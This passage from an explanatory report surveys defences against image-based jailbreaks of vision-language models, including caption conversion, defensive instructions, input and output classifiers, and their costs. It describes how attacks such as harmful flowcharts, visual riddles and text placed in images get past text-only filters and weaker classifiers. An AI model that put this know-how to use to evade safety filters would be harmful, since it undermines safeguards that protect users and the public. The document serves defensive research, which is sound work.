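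The conversion also has to produce a request that the model can recognise as harmful. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, reported that attaching an unrelated picture to an encoded typed request could make such defences more effective, apparently because they run only when there is an image. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) then found that the picture cut attack success by as much as 63 points when they gave ECSO the decoded request. That reduction shrank to 3 points when ECSO received only the encoded request, as it would in practice.

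DefenSee, the newer method from Wang and colleagues, extracts any lettering and has GPT-4o describe two processed versions of the image. It then adds all this text to a prompt with an instruction to refuse harmful requests. With DefenSee, lettering attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time on MiniGPT-4 and almost never on LLaVA. But on images that combined lettering with pictures, removing the text-extraction step raised attack success only from 1.79% to 1.90%, a difference of about two requests. GPT-4o's descriptions may have included the lettering anyway, or the instruction to refuse may have prevented most of the attacks.

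### What a description leaves out

Converting an image to text works best when the harmful meaning is in the words. A description of a flowchart can list every box but omit the order of the steps. In the object-replacement attack by Azulay and colleagues, an accurate description might mention a banana in a suitcase, but the danger comes from the surrounding scene. A description of a visual riddle can list every drawing without giving the answer. If the describing model works out the hidden meaning, its description may trigger a refusal, but the defence then depends on that model's ability to solve the puzzle.

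Replacing an image with a caption can also cause wrong answers to harmless questions. In one example from Gou and colleagues, a general caption of a photograph of two elephants left out their positions, so the model answered a question about the picture incorrectly. It answered correctly when given a caption that was written with the question in mind and included the positions. ECSO limits such errors by replacing an image with a caption only when the model judges its first answer harmful.

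### Adding a defensive instruction

AdaShield adds a safety instruction to the prompt and leaves the image unchanged. AdaShield-S always uses the same instruction, while AdaShield-A has another language model adapt it to the request. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on harmful flowcharts in their FC-Attack study. They counted a request as answered if any of its three flowcharts worked. By that measure, the attack's average success rate across seven models fell from 58.6% to 6.9% with AdaShield-S and 1.7% with AdaShield-A.

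They also tested the models on MM-Vet, a set of 218 harmless questions about images. The table shows the results with and without AdaShield-A.

| Model | Harmful flowchart requests answered | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% → 0% | 58.0 → 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 0% | 71.0 → 64.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% → 0% | 64.8 → 63.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% → 4% | 64.2 → 59.9 |
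| LLaVA-NeXT | 92% → 0% | 38.8 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 90% → 6% | 55.0 → 49.8 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 90% → 2% | 53.1 → 36.7 |

LLaVA-NeXT became much safer and lost only 2 points, while GPT-4o mini lost 9 points to stop an attack that had rarely worked on it. InternVL-2.5 lost almost a third of its score. Its recognition score fell by about 20 points but its text-reading score fell by only 9, so the instruction impaired much more than its ability to read text.

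The weights and images stayed the same, so the image vectors must already have carried enough information for the models to refuse. This is evidence against the idea that safety training has no influence over requests in images. The result fits the framing account, because changing the wording changed the outcome. It also fits the displaced-signal account if the instruction strengthens the refusal signal or lowers the threshold for refusing. A lower threshold would also explain some of the lost usefulness.

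However, the test doesn't show that the models were responding to harm in the charts. Zhang and colleagues didn't report giving them harmless flowcharts with the same instruction. A model that refused every flowchart would also reduce attack success to zero, and MM-Vet's general questions might not reveal this behavior.

A defensive instruction can also miss the image. SAGE, another defence, pastes the user's typed message into a template with instructions to analyse it for safety. In one example from Zhang, Guan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused a harmful request disguised as a typed maths problem. When they moved the problem into an image, SAGE pasted only the harmless typed message that accompanied it into the template, and the model answered.

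### Filters on the input

A separate classifier can block a harmful request before the model receives it, but only if the classifier can read the input that contains the request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested three classifiers on 100 harmful requests, first typed and then as plain text in an image. The typed message with each image only asked the model to answer the question shown.

| Classifier | Accepts | Typed requests blocked | Requests in images blocked |
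|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Text and images | 99 | 99 |

The text-only filters fail because they never receive the image, as the token-channel account predicts. A chatbot can therefore have this weakness even if its underlying model doesn't. How much this matters depends on the model. Without a filter, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 3% of typed requests and 6% of requests in images, while Pixtral 12B gave them to 60% of requests in images. The text-only filters left Pixtral's rate at 59% and 61%, while GuardReasoner-VL cut it to 2%.

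The total number of refusals can hide this failure. When the requests were in images, InternVL3-8B with a text-only filter refused 91 out of 100, and InternVL3-8B with GuardReasoner-VL refused all 100. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of the requests, while the text-only filter blocked none, so all 91 refusals in the first system came from the model itself.

Classifiers that catch more harmful requests may also block more harmless ones. Judging from the published differences, WildGuard blocked 78 of 100 harmless typed questions chosen to sound harmful and 13 of 100 ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked about 10 of the harmful-sounding questions and 1 of the ordinary ones.

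A safety classifier that accepts images can still perform poorly. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which takes both text and images, reduced FC-Attack's average success rate only from 58.6% to 51.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such detectors are better at recognising visual content than text in an image. But *SingGuard* (2026) found that the same classifier was poor at recognising pictures too. The classifier's F1 score was 0.0025 on pictures of weapons and averaged 0.47 across six image sets. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier catches most harmful items with few false alarms.

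Newer classifiers do much better. SingGuard's 4-billion-parameter version averaged 0.91 on those six sets. *Shieldstral* reports an average F1 of 0.84 for its 3-billion-parameter classifier on other tests that include images. No classifier in the SingGuard comparison scored above 0.87 on hateful memes, the hardest set. A meme can combine a harmless caption with a harmless picture to make a hateful point, so a classifier has to assess the two together.

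Attackers can also design images to evade these filters. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack that got past almost all of OpenAI's moderation checks and still often worked when GuardReasoner-VL screened the input.

### Filters on the output

An output filter reads the model's answer, so it works the same way whether the request was typed, drawn or in code. Azulay and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier with only 0.6 billion parameters, on answers to their visual cipher. The classifier flagged most harmful answers and few refusals. In a summary for general readers, they say such a filter catches "the vast majority" of harmful answers and costs little to run. They attribute the misses partly to the classifier's small size and partly to errors in their own labels.

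The result is promising, but the test made false alarms easy to avoid. A refusal usually looks nothing like instructions for causing harm, and the user loses little if one is blocked. The test didn't include helpful answers about medicines, crime or computer security, which are harder to tell apart from harmful ones. An answer also counted as flagged if the classifier labelled it unsafe or controversial. That broad definition catches more harmful answers, but it would probably also block more harmless ones on sensitive subjects.

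False alarms matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million answers, it would block 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless answers for every harmful one. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection, because an attacker needs only one harmful answer to get through.

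An output filter can also miss harm that depends on the image. In one riddle attack, Azulay and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-235B for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants, which can cause botulism. The passage they print mentions a beekeeper, a child and "life-giving amber". Their judges had access to the intended request and counted the post as harmful, but a filter that reads only the post could easily classify it as a harmless piece about bees. Giving the filter the user's images as well might help, but the filter would then have to solve the riddle.

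### Cost and delay

Wang and colleagues timed several defences on 50 harmless and 50 harmful requests. They separately measured how often MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA refused harmless MM-Vet questions when each defence was in place.

| Defence | Average time per request | Harmless questions refused, MiniGPT-4 | Harmless questions refused, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 seconds | Not reported | Not reported |
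| AdaShield-A | 5.3 seconds | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| DefenSee | 6.7 seconds | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| ECSO | Over 15 seconds | 3.9% | 3.2% |

ECSO is slow because it calls the model twice when it judges the first answer harmless and four times otherwise. Half the requests in the timing test were harmful, so the average delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use. Its low refusal rate is weak evidence in its favor, since it also stopped few attacks in the same study.

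This timing test did not include classifiers. Shieldstral gives its score in a single pass, while GuardReasoner-VL takes longer because it writes out its reasoning first. An input filter can stop a request before the main model processes it. An output filter has to wait for the answer or check it as the model writes, as Qwen3Guard-Stream can.

### What would remain after better training

Converting images to text and adding instructions about images mainly make a model refuse harmful requests in images as reliably as typed ones. If training already did this, there would be little reason to use either fix.

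Companies would still need output filters, because chatbots sometimes answer typed harmful requests too. Gemini 3 Flash answered most of the harmful requests that Azulay and colleagues typed in cipher. Input filters would remain useful as a second check, but a company whose filter reads only text would still have to replace it or add one that reads images, because training the chatbot doesn't change the filter.

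Assistants that read other people's documents would still need protection against planted instructions, because refusal training doesn't cover harmless ones. One option is to extract the text from an image and mark it as untrusted, which *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found effective.
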